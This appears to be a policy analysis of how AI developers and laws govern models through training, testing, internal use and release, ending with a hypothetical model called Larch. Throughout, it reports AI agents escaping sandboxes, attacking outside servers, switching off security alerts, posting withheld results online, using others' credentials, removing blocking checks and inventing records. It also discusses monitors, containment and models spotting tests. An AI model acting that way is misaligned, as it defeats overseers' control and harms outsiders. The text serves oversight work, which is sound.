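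| Who may stop the activity | OpenAI: on-call teams, or an automatic stop if the model reaches the internet. Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer. Meta: two named officials. Silent: Google. Unclear: xAI | OpenAI: on-call teams. Anthropic: a classifier or the partner's monitor. Meta: the same officials. Silent: Google. Unclear: xAI | OpenAI: leadership and on-call teams. Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google: an unnamed "governance function". Meta: the same officials. Unclear: xAI | The company's leaders; in the EU, also the Commission |
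| Who outside is told | Assessors, for selected OpenAI runs. No general legal duty | The outside tester, if there is one. No general legal duty | California's emergency office, every three months; readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, for some models | The public, through a report on the model; in the EU, the Commission |

Outsiders learn least about training and testing. OpenAI began to address this in mid-September by releasing a framework for publishing cases of misalignment, along with six reports. The earliest case dated from October 2025, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI described the set as incomplete, and the company decides what to include. It had known that its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but did not disclose this because it did not consider it a security incident.

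Officials do not learn much more. In California, a single science adviser reviews the quarterly summaries on internal use, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. An earlier version of the bill would have made these summaries public, but companies opposed it. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, it voluntarily told the White House, Axios reported.

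### Why the requirements differ

A developer cannot rely on a model's alignment while still working on that alignment. A checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning may have most of the model's skill but little of the later training meant to restrain it. Training can also make behaviour worse, as happened at OpenAI when agents were rewarded for cheating, so a reassuring result from one checkpoint may not hold for a later one. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and gives alignment more weight once staff start using the model.

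The developer can still use signs of misalignment to manage a training run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting the flags that the company's monitors raise at successive steps of reinforcement learning. If the count rises, the company may investigate, change the training or pause the run. This lets it measure alignment during training, before it has to depend on the model being aligned.

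Dangerous-capability tests depend even more on containment, because testers often remove safeguards on purpose. OpenAI (2026) explained this on 4 August, when it disclosed that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended limits of a test. It blamed the partners' test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing capabilities. An unchanged setup that was adequate for last year's model may therefore fail with this year's.

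After release, the number of users matters more. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in a million tasks. If customers give it 100 million tasks a day, the developer should expect 100 failures every day. If staff give it 20,000 tasks a day, the developer should expect one failure about every 50 days. But when staff use the model, it may have access to the company's code, computing clusters and security systems, so a single failure could be worse than any that customers encounter.

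One of OpenAI's internal agents switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent interpreted the instruction as covering notifications from the monitoring system. An outside customer could give the same instruction, but the customer's agent would not normally have permission to turn off OpenAI's security alerts. Companies can reduce this danger by limiting what an internal agent may change, even if the model gets no better at understanding instructions.

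Isolation is also much less practical after release, because many customers want a model that can use their files, tools and accounts. A developer can train a model on a cluster with no internet access, although some tasks become harder to set up. A customer's coding agent needs access to the customer's code to do its job.

### Why refusals and account checks do little in a test

Refusal training works against harmful requests, and account checks help a company find and cut off the customers who make them. Both safeguards are designed for users who intend harm, and a test environment usually has none. The accounts belong to the developer or its partner, and the tester has legitimate reasons to ask for an attack.

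Once a tester has removed a model's refusals to measure its full ability, those refusals cannot protect anyone if the model leaves the practice environment. A model with its refusals intact might still cause harm outside it, because the harmful step may not appear in any request. The July agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, so there was no suspicious customer to block and no explicit request to refuse.

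Other parts of a public product can help in tests. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its product made agents far less likely to attack infrastructure. A tester could keep clear limits on permitted targets while removing the model's refusals to attack the practice targets. Whether the model respects those limits depends on its alignment, so the tester still needs containment in case it doesn't.

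Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares such an accident to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who were never passengers. Release safeguards concern what a customer may get from the model, so they don't cover people such as the owner of a server that an agent attacks, who may have no dealings with the developer.

### Thresholds that a model crosses between tests

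A rule tied to a test result cannot take effect until somebody runs the test. Suppose a training run uses computing power at a constant rate. The developer tests the model on day 45 and finds nothing alarming, but the model crosses a dangerous threshold on day 50. If the next test is due when the total computing power used has doubled, it will take place on day 90, which is 40 days after the model crossed the threshold. If it is due when the total has quadrupled, the delay will be 130 days.

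In early frameworks from 2023, OpenAI promised tests at every doubling of effective compute and Anthropic promised them at every fourfold increase, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's interval. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase. It inferred that a model's risk could conceivably change over a threefold increase or less, which Anthropic's interval might miss.

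That is a fair argument for frequent tests, but in-context learning is only one ability and is not dangerous by itself. Computing power has also become a worse guide to when a test is due. OpenAI pointed out in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A model could therefore become much more capable long before its total compute doubled.

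Astra shows how this can happen. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities only after a few days of evaluations in early August, and it has not said when during training the model may have gained them. OpenAI had already begun to tighten security during Astra's development, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But it then had to pause some Astra work, so that work had evidently been running in conditions OpenAI considered inadequate for a possibly Critical model.

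Developers can reduce the delay by testing more often, and OpenAI has built automated evaluations for that purpose. These evaluations are only as good as their tasks, so OpenAI also has experts carry out slower investigations. Developers can also assume that a model has crossed a threshold whenever they cannot rule it out. OpenAI did this with Astra and applied stricter rules 25 days before it confirmed the designation.

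Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to leave a margin. In the example above, if the model had reached an alert threshold on day 40, the test on day 45 would have detected this. A margin is less useful if an ability appears suddenly, and a wide one will delay models that never become dangerous. It also matters who responds to the alert. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a rule under which bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the response. The April 2026 version of Google's framework requires approval of a safety case but refers only to an unnamed governance function.

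A rule triggered by a model's stage of development removes much of the problem, because the safeguards are already in place when the ability appears. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI did not first need a test result showing that the model was dangerous. The September case is more convincing than OpenAI's replay of the July incident, because OpenAI had designed the new system around that incident. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped.

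A drawback is that harmless runs have to meet the same requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until these met the new standard. The August delays held up even OpenAI's safety and alignment research. Monitoring also requires additional computing on a continuing basis. If the inference OpenAI monitors made up 40% of its computing, a 20% overhead on that inference would add 8% to the total.

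OpenAI's rule is a compromise that applies by stage, but only to runs with tools and only to models at Sol's level or above. A small model solving arithmetic puzzles without tools does not need the full system. OpenAI has to estimate a new model's general level before the run. This is easier than measuring whether the model can defeat a particular kind of hardened software, but the estimate can still be wrong. It may therefore make sense to isolate every run that executes code, since many runs can share the same infrastructure, and to reserve the most expensive monitoring for capable models.

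### What isolation does to the evidence

Strict isolation makes a test safer but less like real use. A sealed environment has no strangers, live accounts or public websites unless the testers imitate them. A test without internet access would probably have revealed Claude's false witness account to the police only if the testers had thought to build a convincing imitation of the website.

More capable models are also better at detecting simulated environments. OpenAI warns that they can spot inconsistencies in artificial data and tool responses, and obstacles that look like part of a test. A new generation of models may easily recognize an environment as artificial even if the previous generation did not.

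Tests can make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI studied "metagaming", in which models reason about how a test works, and found that models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what a test measures help explain the gap. For example, a model might take a warning in a hacking exercise for part of the puzzle.

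The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help a company choose the better of two models, but they give a poor estimate of how often either will misbehave. A safety case arguing that failures are rare needs an accurate estimate of the failure rate. The study concerned responses to warnings, so it doesn't show whether tests also exaggerate other faults. A model that was deliberately hiding its aims could appear safer in tests than in real use.

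OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic by having different models continue real conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed. If the task involves tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a saved copy of the code and the original session's tool calls and responses. The model under test can then depart from the original session without affecting a live system. But the simulated responses may contradict one another, and the model may detect this.

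The company also uses auditor agents, which change a task or its environment, watch how the model reacts and adjust their next attempt. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and replaced lost records with invented ones without telling the user. Auditors can find rare failures that a fixed set of tasks would miss. But because they search for failures on purpose, the number they find does not show how often such failures would occur in ordinary work.

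Another remedy is to give a model limited access to real work and watch it closely. In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Transformer, OpenAI took the model out of internal use, improved the safeguards and then restored it. In what appears to be its account of the same model, OpenAI says it based new evaluations on what it had observed. It concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, so tests need to be combined with limited, monitored deployment that the company can pause.

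This produces better evidence, but outsiders may bear part of the risk. They also may not hear about incidents promptly. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least 10 weeks after it happened. Safeguards can also obscure the evidence. If a monitor blocks an agent's first forbidden step, nobody learns whether the agent would have stopped by itself before taking a second. A developer could resume the blocked session in a simulation to find out, though the result would depend on whether the model detected the simulation.

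The conflict between isolation and realism is less severe if developers separate tests of ability from tests of behaviour. Testers may need to remove a model's refusals to measure whether it can break into a hardened system, but they can usually install the target software in a sealed network. Testing whether the model leaves other people's systems alone requires realistic surroundings, but its safeguards can stay on. The riskiest arrangement is to combine reduced safeguards with a live connection, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July. Some attacks may be hard to reproduce in a sealed network, so a test there could underestimate a model's ability. Accepting that risk seems better than using strangers' computers to get a more accurate score.

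### One model from first checkpoint to release

Suppose OpenAI starts training a model called Larch in early 2027 and plans to sell it in the United States and Europe. OpenAI saves the first checkpoint during pretraining, after 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Larch has no tools yet, so the monitoring rule does not apply. The main binding rule is California's requirement that a large developer follow its published framework, including its provisions on protecting unreleased weights, so the law holds OpenAI to a standard it chose itself. On a strict reading, even this duty may not cover Larch until its training passes 10²⁶ operations. European law may also cover this stage of training once OpenAI puts Larch on the market there.

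When reinforcement learning begins, Larch gets a command line inside a sandbox. At this stage, OpenAI's company policy bans live internet access and requires monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines, which the company is still putting into practice, give senior managers vetoes. Federal guidance advises senior leaders to start the run only if they are satisfied with the risk. According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance also suggests placing canaries in the environment, which are decoys, such as fake passwords, that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

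In the third week, Larch finds a flaw in the network and reaches an outside website. Training stops automatically under company policy. Since the visit harms nobody, OpenAI probably has no legal duty to report it. Federal guidance encourages the company to share the details with NIST and the NSA, and to check that its monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before it restarts the agents.

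Halfway through training, testers switch off Larch's refusals and have it attack practice software. Isolation and monitoring are again company policy. The results are so strong that OpenAI cannot rule out Critical ability, so its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards for the rest of Larch's development. Whether California could enforce that requirement is debatable. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that covers its legal obligations, and says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. The company could therefore argue that breaking the safeguards requirement would not violate the framework covered by the law. California could reply that OpenAI published both documents and must not mislead the public about either.

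OpenAI next wants its engineers to use Larch. Under company policy, the model must pass a safety review, and OpenAI must monitor all the work it does with tools. California and New York law require OpenAI to review whether its safeguards are adequate before using Larch extensively internally. California also requires regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. From January 2028, according to Transformer, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but they will not have to judge whether the plan is adequate.

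If Anthropic had trained Larch, and the model advanced the frontier, the company would also have to wait 14 days before using it to research how to make future models more capable. Amodei announced this rule on 30 November as an experiment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The rule is company policy and applies once training ends, even if no test has found anything dangerous.

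Before release, OpenAI gives government agencies and independent safety organisations access to Larch, as it promised to do with Astra. It also gives them guidance and security measures for testing the riskier abilities. This is company policy too. Californian law does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment, so OpenAI does not yet have to publish a report on the model.

Legal duties are most extensive at release. OpenAI must publish that report in California. In Europe, it must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model if the model poses a serious systemic risk. OpenAI's own framework also requires sufficient safeguards before deployment. Refusals and account checks become useful at release because Larch has users OpenAI does not know for the first time.

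If OpenAI cancelled the release at the last moment, it would not have to publish the Californian report. It could argue that the European rules had never applied, unless it had sold another version of the same base model. Engineers could keep using Larch, subject to the state laws on internal use. OpenAI could also put Larch through another round of reinforcement learning, and company policy would again set the detailed limits on that training.
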